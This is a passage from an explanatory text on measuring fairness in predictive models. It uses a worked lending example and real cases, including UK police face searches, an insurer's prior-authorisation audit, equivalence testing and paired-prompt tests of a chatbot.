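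There are two exceptions. The groups may have the same base rate, or b may be zero, which means that nobody who would default gets a loan and every approval is right. In the second case, if the lender also wants flags to be equally reliable, the model must approve everyone who would repay, so its predictions must be perfect.

The lender could try to remove a difference by changing the refusal threshold for group B alone. The following table uses invented figures to show what might happen.

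| Threshold for group B | Repayers approved (of 600) | Defaulters approved (of 400) | All approved | Approved who repay | What now equals group A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter | 360 | 20 | 380 | 94.7% | Predictive value of approvals |
| Original | 540 | 80 | 620 | 87.1% | Both error rates |
| More lenient | 570 | 190 | 760 | 75.0% | Selection rate |

The stricter threshold makes approvals equally reliable in both groups, but the lender refuses 240 people in group B who would have repaid, up from 60. The lenient threshold gives both groups the same number of loans, but 190 of group B's loans end in default, up from 80.

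Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that the conflict also affects scores. They considered calibration within groups together with two conditions that resemble equalised odds. The first requires people who would default to have the same average score in each group, and the second requires the same for people who would repay.

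The lender's numbers show why all three conditions cannot hold. Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average score of people who would default, the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its default rate, so

- in group A, 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2, which gives x = (1 − y)/4;
- in group B, 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4, which gives x = 2(1 − y)/3.

Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means every defaulter would need a score of 100% and everyone else a score of zero.

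Perfect prediction and equal base rates are therefore the only exceptions. When base rates are equal, a model can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, but a more useful model may not meet them. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can approximately meet all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to human judgement too, so the lender couldn't avoid the problem by going back to loan officers.

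The theorem also clarified a public dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Critics found that it more often overestimated the risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. Its defenders replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both claims can be true when rearrest rates differ between the groups.

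### Choosing a measure for a decision

Which measure to compare across groups depends on what people do with the output and who is harmed by a mistake. Refusing a loan harms an applicant who would have repaid, so the lender has good reason to start with the false positive rate. In screening for a treatable cancer, the worse mistake is usually to miss a case, so the true positive rate comes first. If the lender sent flagged applicants to a fraud investigator, the predictive value of a flag would matter more, because it determines what share of the people under investigation did nothing wrong.

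Calibration matters most when a person reads the score and weighs it against other information, as judges and doctors do. Kleinberg and colleagues consider calibration essential for a risk tool, but add that knowing about unequal errors may still be important.

The selection rate suits decisions meant to spread an opportunity, such as showing people a job advertisement, but it is a poor measure for diagnosis. If a disease is twice as common in one group, equal rates of diagnosis would require doctors to miss cases in that group or to diagnose healthy people in the other. Some legal tests use the selection ratio regardless of which measure the developer prefers.

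The lender can set its limit on one measure and still publish the others, so an applicant who cares more about access to loans than about wrongful refusals could see the 0.82.

### Unequal errors from an accurate model

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues showed in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) that error rates can differ between groups even with the best possible model, one that gives the true probability of an outcome given the information available. A gap in error rates therefore does not prove that somebody built the model badly.

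Suppose the lender knows only each applicant's income. In both groups, 10% of higher earners and 50% of lower earners default, and the model flags all lower earners. Group A has 800 higher earners and 200 lower earners, while group B has 400 and 600. The model flags 100 of the 820 people in group A who would repay, or 12%, and 300 of the 660 in group B, or 45%. Its predicted probability of default is correct for each income level and it applies the same rule to everyone, yet its false positive rate is nearly four times as high in group B.

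The lender could close this gap by refusing more good applicants in group A, which would not help group B. Equal performance is therefore an unreliable sign of fairness when the data reflect a real disparity, in this case in income.

Pfohl and colleagues used causal diagrams to determine when to expect such gaps. The income example is a case of *covariate shift*, where the groups differ in their application details, but people with the same details default equally often. Under *label shift*, the groups differ in how often people default, but defaulters have the same mix of details in both groups, and so do people who repay. Of the six settings they compared, only label shift guarantees equal error rates, and only if the model does not use group membership.

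Their remedy is to compare like with like, alongside the ordinary comparison. The lender first picks a control variable that might explain the gap, such as income. It then reweights the whole pool of applicants to have the same income mix as group B, giving each applicant a weight proportional to the chance that someone with that income belongs to group B. The statistic of interest is

T = group B's error rate − the reweighted pool's error rate

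In the income example, the reweighted pool also has a false positive rate of 45%, so T is zero and income accounts for the whole gap. If T were 5 points, something other than income would account for those points. The lender can also control for the model's score. Any remaining difference would mean that people with the same score default at different rates in the two groups.

Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census survey data, divided by race and ethnicity. Differences in people's recorded details explained a good part of the performance gaps in models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. These differences generally did not explain the gaps in models that predicted enrolment in public health insurance. Adding information about a person's group to those models improved the predictions for nearly every group.

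A model can have a T of zero and still be unacceptable. Under covariate shift, a very inaccurate model that ignores group membership would pass the income check, because it predicts equally badly for everyone with the same income. The lender therefore has to check separately that the model predicts well in each group. Explaining a gap by income also does not justify it, since the difference in income may itself result from discrimination.

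### Missing applicants and biased labels

The lender has labels only for people it lent to, and this *selection bias* can reverse a comparison. In the first example, the model wrongly flags 10% of creditworthy applicants in both groups. Suppose that in 2024, loan officers accepted all the creditworthy applicants in group A but turned down 150 of the 600 in group B, including 50 of the 60 whom the model flags. The test data then contain 450 creditworthy people from group B, of whom the model flags 10, or 2.2%. The model would appear to favour group B because the officers had already refused most of the creditworthy applicants it wrongly flags in that group.

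Whether the lender can correct this depends on how the officers decided. If they relied only on details in the application, the lender can give extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones, provided the officers accepted some applicants of every kind. If they also relied on an unrecorded impression from an interview, and that impression predicted default, reweighting applicants by their recorded details will not be enough. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that when selection depends on both the outcome and either group membership or personal details, even tests that control for the score may be invalid. The lender must therefore state its assumption about how the officers chose. It could also get direct evidence by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, accepting that some will default.

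Labels can carry past bias even when the data include everyone, as medical costs did in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues. COMPAS predicts arrest rather than crime, so if police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, its members will look more dangerous in the data than they are.

Suppose that 30 of the 60 people the lender wrongly flagged in group B had missed payments during a bad month. Staff would have given group A customers a payment holiday, but they recorded these 30 people as defaults, so the table counts their wrongful refusals as correct predictions. The records now show 570 people in group B who repaid, 30 of whom were flagged, for a false positive rate of 5.3%. By the standard staff applied to group A, the rate is still 10%.

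More data of the same kind would not reveal this error, because the new labels would have the same bias. Someone has to investigate how the labels were produced, for instance by giving reviewers a sample of loan files with the customers' group hidden. The selection rate is also worth reporting here because it doesn't depend on labels.

### Face searches on the UK Police National Database

UK police provide an unusually detailed recent example of a system in use. Investigators compare a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, with photographs police have taken of people in custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police make about 25,000 of these searches a month, using a collection of some 19 million custody photographs.

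The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives error rates for the software used on the database, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The laboratory tested it with pictures of 401 volunteers, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, and a reference set of about 180,000 custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches with a photograph of the volunteer in the reference set and 3,914 without one, so any match in the second group was false.

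The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. In the table, the false match rate corresponds to the false positive rate, and the correct match rate to the true positive rate.

| Volunteers | False matches, threshold 0.7 | False matches, threshold 0.8 | False matches, threshold 0.9 | Correct matches, threshold 0.8 | Correct matches, threshold 0.9 |
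| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian, female | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian, male | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black, female | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black, male | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| White, female | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White, male | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| All | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0% | 99.0% | 91.9% |

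The type of error that differs between groups depends on the threshold. At 0.8 the software finds nearly everyone, but most of its false matches involve Black women and Asian people. At 0.9 it makes no false matches in this test, but it misses 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men. The false match rate at 0.8 was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that, at certain settings, the false match rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women. That is correct at a threshold of 0.8, but the 0.1% rate for white women comes from only about one false match in roughly 800 searches, and one more would have about halved the ratio. The difference between the two rates, nearly ten percentage points, is much more stable.

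Wilding and Boffey also obtained documents on how police chose the threshold. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold to reduce it. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches with a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The documents don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. The laboratory used mostly clear pictures, so a high threshold could miss more correct matches with blurred CCTV images than it did in the test.

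The authorities would not disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the set. In the laboratory's results, the correct match rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.8 and below, where false match rates differ between groups. Police were therefore probably using a setting with a substantial gap between groups in false match rates.

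The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match harms somebody in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the CCTV picture. The laboratory therefore estimated who would appear as the top false candidate at a threshold of 0.7 if police searched for people in proportion to arrests in 2021/22. Black women would make up 9% of these candidates but only 1% of arrests in the six groups, while White men would make up 29% of candidates and 69% of arrests. If police searched for equal numbers of people from each group, Black women's share of false candidates would be 37%, so the result depends on whom police search for as well as on the software.

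These are laboratory results, and police officers are supposed to check every match and look for other evidence. The police had recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, although nobody knows how many people officers questioned by mistake. The human check is weaker than the rules suggest. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, the police inspectorate found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that some checked too little before acting. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

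The figures apply to one version of one product. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions had much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says can run without significant differences between groups.

### Combinations of attributes

The police results also show why examining one attribute at a time is not enough. At the 0.8 threshold, the false match rate was 5.5% for Black volunteers and 3.8% for female volunteers. No one could infer from those two figures that the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Among Asian volunteers, men had the higher rate, although that difference could be due to chance.

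Separate comparisons can even hide a gap completely. Suppose the lender's false positive rate is 5% for men in group A and women in group B, and 15% for women in group A and men in group B. If the four sets of people are the same size, women and men both average 10%, and so do groups A and B.

The lender should therefore report combinations, but their number grows quickly. Two genders, three ethnic groups and four age bands make 24 combinations, which would leave about 16 of the police test's volunteers in each. The lender can name in advance the combinations where it has most reason to expect harm, such as older women or young men from one ethnic minority, and report the others as exploratory. It should merge small groups only if it has reason to think the model works similarly for them, because a category such as "other" may contain groups with very different error rates.

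### Missing group information

The volunteers in the police test stated their own gender and ethnicity, but the lender may know the ethnicity of only some of its applicants, or of none. Leaving out applicants who didn't state their ethnicity is safe only if the model makes errors at the same rate for them as for everyone else in their group.

The lender can calculate how much the missing answers might matter. Suppose the model flags 140 of the 1,400 people in groups A and B who would repay, and that 200 of the 1,400, half from each group, did not state their group. The model flags 30 of these 200. Among people who answered, it flags 65 of 700 in group A (9.3%) and 45 of 500 in group B (9.0%), which are nearly equal rates. But if all 30 belong to group B, the rates including people who did not answer are 8.1% for A and 12.5% for B. If all 30 belong to group A, the rates are 11.9% and 7.5%.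 The true difference could be as large as 4.4 points in either direction, so these data cannot support a claim that the difference is within a 3-point limit.

Some organisations infer people's ethnicity from their names and addresses. Random mistakes in the inference mix the groups together and make a gap look smaller. If the true false positive rates are 10% and 14%, the groups are equally large, and the method puts 20% of each group in the other, the measured rates will be 10.8% and 13.2%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, which is below the lender's limit. The mistakes may also not be random. A method that relies on postcodes will tend to misclassify members of a minority who live in mostly white areas. If they are also richer than the rest of their group, the model probably flags fewer of them, and leaving them out of the minority's figures would make its error rate look too high.

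The lender can check the method by asking a random sample of applicants to volunteer their ethnicity, for use only in testing. Comparing their answers with the inferred groups would show how often the method is wrong, and whether it is wrong more often for applicants the model refuses.

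## How much data a claim about a group needs

The lender tested its model on 600 men and 200 women who had repaid their loans and measured the same false positive rate for both, but that result could not support its claim. The usual significance test assumes that there is no difference between the groups and calculates how surprising the data would be if that were true. Because the test starts from this assumption, it cannot also provide evidence for it, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*. Even so, people tend to conclude that no difference exists when the data are unsurprising.

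Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of one group and 15% of another, and someone tests it on 200 people from each. The test's *statistical power*, its chance of detecting a difference of that size, is only about 33%. About two times in three, the tester would report "no significant difference" even though the model wrongly flags people in one group 50% more often than in the other.

Researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments, 59 of which based the claim on a non-significant result. Similarly, in fairness testing, *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), a paper on clinical risk models, uses "fair" as shorthand for "no statistical evidence of differential model performance".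 Almost any model meets that definition if the sample is small enough. The paper is open about this shorthand and treats actual harm to patients as a separate matter.

### The interval and the band

The lender's test plan avoids the problem by comparing a confidence interval with a tolerance band. If the two groups have error rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ people, the 95% interval for the difference is

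(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

As before, an interval entirely inside the band rules out a meaningful difference, an interval entirely outside it establishes one, and any other interval is inconclusive. The table applies this rule to error rates of 10% and 12%, with a band of 5 percentage points either way.

| People per group | Difference, with 95% interval | Significance test | Comparison with the band |
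| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 2 points (−4.1 to 8.1) | Not significant | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | 2 points (−0.7 to 4.7) | Not significant | Within tolerance |
| 5,000 | 2 points (0.8 to 3.2) | Significant | Within tolerance |

The significance test gives the same result for 200 people as for 1,000, although a difference of 8 points is compatible with the smaller sample and not with the larger one. With 5,000 people, the difference is detectable but within tolerance. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* notes that a drug trial can end the same way, mostly when it is very large, with a treatment that is definitely worse than the standard one but still passes. The organisation should then report both that there is a difference and that it is within tolerance, because a 12% error rate means a fifth more errors than a 10% rate, and some of the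 people affected may think that matters. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* similarly notes that patients may care about differences smaller than those the trial's designers chose to rule out.

The confidence level matters too. Trials that aim to show equivalence typically use 90% intervals, according to *Through the looking glass*. If a model's true difference is exactly at the limit, it has about a 5% chance of passing with a 90% interval and about a 2.5% chance with a 95% interval. Either level is defensible if the tester chooses it beforehand.

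The tester can also turn the formula round to find out how many people to include. With a band of δ either way and an expected true difference of D, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + z)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (δ − |D|)²

people. The value of z sets the chance of reaching a pass. For an 80% chance, z is 0.84 if D is well away from zero and 1.28 if D is zero, since the interval could then stick out of the band on either side. For true rates of 10% and 12% and a 5-point band, this gives about 1,700 people per group. The 1,000 in the table were enough only because the measured difference happened to be exactly 2 points. In repeated tests of that size, about 57% would pass.

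If both true rates are 10%, a 5-point band needs about 760 people per group, the lender's 3-point band about 2,100, and a half-point band about 76,000. These figures count only the people used to calculate the error rate. For the false positive rate among women, those are the women who repaid, so if 80% of women repay, the lender needs about 2,600 loans to women for its 3-point band.

The size of the smaller group largely determines the precision. With 600 men and 200 women, the interval extends 4.8 points on each side. Increasing the number of men to a million, with the same 200 women, would only reduce that to 4.2.

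### Anterior's test of its own system

US health insurers check that certain treatments are medically necessary before agreeing to pay for them, a step called prior authorisation. Anterior makes software that reads a patient's records and applies the insurer's written guideline. It recommends either approving the request or escalating it to a person, never refusing it. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, tested one fixed version on 7,166 real cases that nurses had also reviewed, covering 27 guidelines.

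The researchers counted any disagreement with the nurse as an error. The software approved 230 requests that the nurse escalated, and it escalated 203 that the nurse approved, for an error rate of 6.0%. The researchers compared error rates rather than approval rates because the guidelines can rightly lead to different approval rates for different groups. They set a band of 5 percentage points, which they describe as the smallest difference that would be material in this kind of work.

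| Groups compared | Cases | Error rates | Difference in points, 95% interval | Power to detect 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women, men | 6,505 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.74 to 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Aged 22–50, 51 and over | 6,786 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.69 to 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Non-White, White | 920 | 6.7%, 7.3% | −4.82 to 3.68 | 0.51 |
| Lower, higher socioeconomic status | 1,929 | 5.9%, 5.7% | −2.55 to 2.83 | 0.88 |

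Some guidelines produce more errors than others, and the groups may need different treatments. Selvaraj and colleagues therefore also ran regressions that compared people under the same guideline and adjusted for one other attribute at a time. All nine adjusted intervals for sex, age and socioeconomic status stayed inside the band. The three for race and ethnicity extended outside it, at −4.72 to 5.50, −5.01 to 5.69 and −5.79 to 4.67. The researchers called the results for race and ethnicity inconclusive and found no meaningful difference for the other attributes.

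The results for sex and age are strong because their intervals would fit inside a band of 2 points, so they hardly depend on whether 5 was the right choice. As a general standard, though, 5 points is generous for a system with a 6% error rate, because one group could have an error rate of nearly 11% and still be within tolerance.

On race, the unadjusted interval lies inside the band, which is a pass under the rule alone. Selvaraj and colleagues declined to count it, partly because the power was below their minimum of 0.80. But power is most useful for planning a test, and once the interval is known, it shows directly which differences the data rule out. The adjusted results are a better reason for caution, though they fall only narrowly outside the band. With 90% intervals, all three would probably have fallen just inside it, and the company could have announced a pass.

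The claim would have been weak, since an error rate of 6.7% among 164 non-White patients is only 11 errors. "Non-White" also combines groups that may have little in common. If 6 of the 11 errors had been among 40 Black patients, their error rate would have been 15% and the rate for everyone else in the category 4%, but the comparison between White and non-White patients would have looked the same. The published results also don't show how many of each group's errors were unnecessary escalations and how many were wrong approvals. An unnecessary escalation delays a patient's treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, so two groups with the same total error rate could be affected quite differently.

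The nurses' decisions are a reasonable standard for whether the software does what trained staff would do, but they cannot show whether staff and software share a bias. If nurses tended to escalate requests from patients with disorganised records, and those patients were more often poor, software that did the same would score as correct. The paper also does not state whether the nurses saw the software's recommendation before they decided. Seeing it could have raised agreement for every group. A second set of reviewers could check a sample without seeing the recommendation or the patient's demographic details.

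Missing information is the biggest weakness. Race or ethnicity was absent from the records of 86.9% of patients and usable insurance details from 65.2%, and the researchers excluded those cases from the corresponding comparisons. They argue that this reflects the information available to the software. But a patient's race can affect how doctors write the notes even if nobody records it, so the software could still make more errors for that patient. The figures imply an error rate of about 7.2% where race was recorded and 5.9% where it was not. Chance could explain this gap, but the gap is still a reason to doubt that the 920 cases with race recorded represent the rest.

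Settling the question would not take a huge effort. By the formula above, if there is no true difference, the unadjusted comparison would have an 80% chance of passing with about 330 non-White patients and White patients in the same proportion as now. If the insurers hold the information, Anterior could probably reach that number by learning the race of about 1,000 of the 6,226 patients whose race is missing.

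All three researchers work for Anterior, which chose the band, the groups and the measure. They say the band was set in advance but don't cite a public, dated plan that would let an outsider confirm it. Still, a company interested only in marketing would be unlikely to publish an inconclusive result on race, and the researchers also call for independent audits. The study is better evidence than most companies offer, and readers who prefer a narrower band can apply one to the published intervals.

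### Small groups behind an overall pass

An organisation that tests only its overall error rate learns almost nothing about a small group. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, calculated how badly this can go. Suppose that a system must fail in fewer than 5% of cases. It fails in 2% of cases for most people but in 15% for a group that makes up 1% of users. The overall failure rate is

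0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 15% = 2.13%

An auditor draws 400 cases at random and passes the system if it fails on at most 11. That is the largest number of failures that would let the auditor conclude with 97.5% confidence that the true failure rate is below 5%. The system has a 0.85 probability of passing.

| Group's share of users | Overall failure rate | Chance of passing, 400 cases | Chance of passing, 1,600 cases | Random cases needed to test the group itself |
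| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.13% | 0.849 | 1.000 | 31,200 |
| 5% | 2.65% | 0.628 | 0.998 | 6,240 |
| 10% | 3.30% | 0.330 | 0.910 | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4.60% | 0.042 | 0.090 | 1,560 |

The overall failure rate is below the 5% limit, so the audit's result is correct and a larger audit would make a pass more likely. The group's failures would push the overall rate over the limit only if the group made up more than 23% of users.

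An audit of 400 cases would include about four people from the 1% group, and if a group's failure rate were 15%, four cases would show no failures about half the time. deVadoss calculates that the auditor needs 312 cases from the group to have an 80% chance of passing it if its true failure rate is 2%. A random sample of all users would need 31,200 cases to include that many. If someone knows who belongs to the group, the auditor can avoid most of that sampling by selecting 312 cases from it directly.

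### Many comparisons at once

If the lender runs a significance test at the 5% level on each of its 24 combinations of gender, ethnicity and age, it has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model treats all 24 groups alike (1 − 0.95²⁴, assuming the tests are independent). The lender therefore needs to correct for multiple testing before concluding that the model treats any group differently.

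The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests, here 24, so that only p-values below 0.0021 count. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the kth with k/24 × 0.05, and flags every group up to the last one that meets its limit. If the three smallest were 0.001, 0.003 and 0.004 and no others met their limits, it would flag all three, where Bonferroni would flag only the first. In exchange, it controls the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups rather than the chance of having any.

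A claim that *all* 24 groups are within tolerance needs no correction. If the claim is false, at least one group lies outside the band, and the lender can make the claim wrongly only if that group passes its own test. But the claim is hard to establish, because if each group has an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all 24 pass would be about 0.5%. If the lender instead announces only the groups that passed, it needs a correction again because it is selecting from its results.

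Eventually the groups become too small for any result to show a disadvantage. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) call this a "resolution limit" in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. They calculated how extreme a group's results must be to count as statistical evidence of a disadvantage. If a model refuses 30% of people overall, it must refuse at least 6 people in a group of 10. If it refuses 90% overall, even refusing everyone in a group is not enough evidence unless the group has at least 35 members.

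Groups quickly become small when researchers divide a dataset by several attributes. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) divides part of Adult Income, a standard census dataset, by four attributes and gets 228 groups with an average of 20 people each. Only about 5 of those 20 have the outcome needed to compare true positive rates.

The usual interval formula also fails at this size. If a model wrongly flags none of a group's 5 creditworthy members, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval has zero width, as if the group's rate were known exactly. When any count in a comparison is below 30, Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian method. They start by treating every possible rate as equally plausible, then update this with the data. They draw many plausible rates for the group and for everyone else, and take the middle 95% of the differences. For the group of 5, the plausible false positive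 rates run from about 0.4% to 46%, which better reflects the uncertainty. Their test checks only whether the interval for the difference includes zero, but the lender can compare the same interval with its band.

Some methods deal with small groups by multiplying each group's gap by that group's share of the population. This reduces false alarms, but it also gives little weight to a serious disadvantage if it affects few people.

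### Verdicts that depend on the computer

Repeating a test on the same model and people should give the same verdict. If the result is close to the limit, the verdict may change because different chips and software round numbers differently. Zhang and Chu (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Same Model, Different People*. They used small statistical models and two language models to score public records on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission, and changed only how the computer carried out the calculations.

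Modest changes in rounding altered about 40 of the smaller language model's 204,204 decisions. The altered decisions differed between two chips, so the outcome for the people concerned depended on the hardware. None of the planned fairness verdicts changed, but when the researchers weighted the records to represent the population, one gap crossed the 5-point limit, rising from 4.999 points to 5.01 on one chip and 5.03 on another.

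The settings that companies use to run models cheaply had larger effects. Mistral Small 3.2, a language model with 24 billion parameters, predicted which people were employed. At full precision it selected 45% of them, and its selection rates for men and women differed by 5.67 percentage points, so it failed. With its numbers stored in 8 bits, it selected 54% and the gap was 4.17 points, so it passed. This doesn't show that the compressed model was fairer, because much of the change came from selecting more people. When both versions selected the same number, the gap was 5.41 points and the model failed again.

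These verdicts came from comparing a single number with the limit. At full precision, the 95% interval for Mistral's gap was 4.3 to 7.0 points, so the result was already inconclusive under the lender's rule. At the thresholds fixed in advance, the lower-precision settings changed 8 of the 22 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the limit and none of the other 58. In one later test at a different threshold, a verdict changed even though its interval excluded the limit, so such an interval makes a change unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

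Zhang and Chu recommend that the auditor, rather than the company, list the acceptable hardware and software settings before the test, run each at least twice, and report the range of results separately from the sampling interval. For the lender, the most important precaution is to test the model exactly as it will run in use.

### Before and after an update

Suppose the lender replaces version 3.2 with version 3.3 and wants to claim that the update narrowed the gap in error rates between women and men. It should score the same fresh cases with both versions. People who get the same decision from both versions then don't affect the change in their group's error rate, which usually makes that change easier to measure.

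Comparing the sizes of two gaps can still mislead, because random variation makes small gaps look bigger than they are when the lender ignores their direction. Suppose the old version's true gap is zero. One sample might put it at 3 points against women and the next at 3 points against men. These average to zero, but if the lender looks only at size, both count as a gap of 3.

*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) gives an example where an update widens the gap from 0 to 5 points. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the measured gap before the update averages about 2 points, while the measured gap after it is almost right on average. The measured increase therefore averages 3 points instead of 5. Averaging ten such periods makes the estimate vary less, but it is still about 2 points too low on average. In 2,000 simulated audits over ten periods,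 a standard 95% interval contained the true increase only 12% of the time.

The method used to build an interval can also lead an audit to report a reduction that did not happen. In another simulation of 2,000 audits, Ceross and Zhu compared two common ways to build an interval from the same resampled data. The intervals had the same width but slightly different positions. With a band of half a point, the first method gave 78 correct verdicts and 3 wrong ones, and left the rest undecided. The second gave 376 correct and 43 wrong, including 13 that reported a reduction when there was none. An organisation that chose the second method because it reaches more verdicts would also get a larger share of them wrong, about 10% instead of 4%. The simulations used simple models, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems.

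Even a real reduction in a gap can be harmful, because a gap also narrows when the better-treated group does worse. In US census data on employment, Ceross and Zhu found that regular updates narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by 0.69 points when every record counted equally, and widened it by 0.53 points when they weighted records to represent the population. The false positive rate for Black people rose in both cases.

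They recommend reporting five things:

- the exact comparison, including the population, period and weights;
- how the auditors obtained the cases and outcomes, with counts for each group;
- the interval and the reasons to trust the method behind it;
- the band, fixed beforehand, and the rule for reaching a verdict;
- each group's error rates under both versions.

The lender can avoid much of the trouble by reporting each version's gap as women's rate minus men's, so that the sign shows the direction. It should also test version 3.3 against the original 3-point band, because a narrower gap may still be too wide.

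Frequent updates also make it more likely that a bad version will pass by luck, because each one requires a new test. deVadoss simulated series of 24 tests in which about 30% of the versions had a failure rate exactly at the limit and should not have passed. When the same test was run afresh each time, at least one of these versions passed in 23% of the simulations. Halving the permitted chance of error at each new test reduced this to 1%, but then only 21% of the good versions passed. A regulator or company has to decide whether it is worse to pass a bad version or reject a good one.

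### Groups too small to test

For a group with too few people, the lender should publish the count and the interval and make no claim about the group. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 4 of the 31 creditworthy applicants from one ethnic minority. By the Bayesian method, the true rate could be between about 5% and 29%. If the rate for other applicants is 10%, the model could be wrongly flagging creditworthy applicants from this group about half as often as others, or nearly three times as often.

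The lender can then look for more data. It could test the model on every past applicant from the group instead of a random sample, add loans from earlier years, or work with other lenders that use the same model. Older loans help only if the relation between application details and default has not changed. The lender could also start the Bayesian calculation from what it knows about similar groups, which narrows the interval. But with 31 people the result would depend heavily on that starting point, so the lender should show the interval both with and without this information.

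If no more data exists, the lender still has to decide what to do about these applicants. It can limit its public claim to the groups it has tested and tell people in the other groups that the claim doesn't cover them. It can also have experienced staff re-examine every refusal in the group, without seeing the model's output, and look for a common cause, such as a foreign credit history that the model cannot process. Reviewing every refusal would be too expensive across all applicants, but a group too small for statistics usually has few enough refusals for someone to read each file.

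## Comparing a chatbot's answers across its users

The lender's screening model has only two possible outputs, and a loan's outcome eventually shows whether the output was right. If the lender also puts a customer service chatbot on its website, it can't measure the chatbot's errors in the same way. A customer who has missed a payment and asks what to do could get many different good answers, so there is no single correct answer to check against. The lender seldom knows who is asking, so it can't easily sort past conversations by ethnicity or first language. Some differences between answers are also appropriate. A self-employed customer needs a different list of documents from an employee, and someone who writes in Polish probably wants a reply in Polish.

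The chatbot may still answer differently depending on who the customer seems to be, based on their name, spelling, dialect or passing remarks. Some chatbots also store such details for later conversations. A tester can check for this by writing two versions of the same request that differ in one such signal, then comparing the answers. This *paired-prompt test* doesn't require knowing any real user's group.

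### How a paired-prompt test works

The test has five steps:

1. Choose requests that resemble what customers really ask, including some where a poor answer would do harm.
2. Write two versions of each request, changing only a name, a dialect, the language or a stated identity. Both versions must contain every fact that the answer depends on. If the less fluent version omits the date of the missed payment, a vaguer answer is the tester's fault.
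3. Send each version several times in new conversations, because chatbots often answer the same request differently each time.
4. Score all the answers by the same written rules, without knowing which version produced them.
5. Average the scores for each version, subtract one average from the other for each request, and analyse these differences.

If the differences have a mean of d and a standard deviation of s across n requests, the 95% interval for the average gap is

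d ± t × s/√n

where t is about 2 for a large test and 2.57 for six requests.

In this invented example, the lender writes each of six requests twice, once in fluent English and once in the English of someone still learning the language. It collects ten answers to each version and scores each one out of 5.

| Request | Fluent version | Less fluent version | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What to do after a missed payment | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
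| How to repay early | 4.8 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| What the interest rate means | 4.4 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| How to appeal against a refusal | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| How to apply with a partner | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Whether income from abroad counts | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Average | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.3 |

The standard deviation of the differences is 0.23, so the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.54 points. If the lender had treated the columns as two unrelated sets of scores, the interval would have run from −0.8 to 1.4. Some requests are much harder than others, and pairing removes that variation because both versions of a request are equally hard.

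This result is undecided with a tolerance band of 0.3 points. Collecting more answers to the same six requests would remove only some of the uncertainty, because the gap also varies from one request to another. If the true gap were 0.2 points and the differences varied as much as they do here, the lender would need about 40 requests for an 80% chance of passing.

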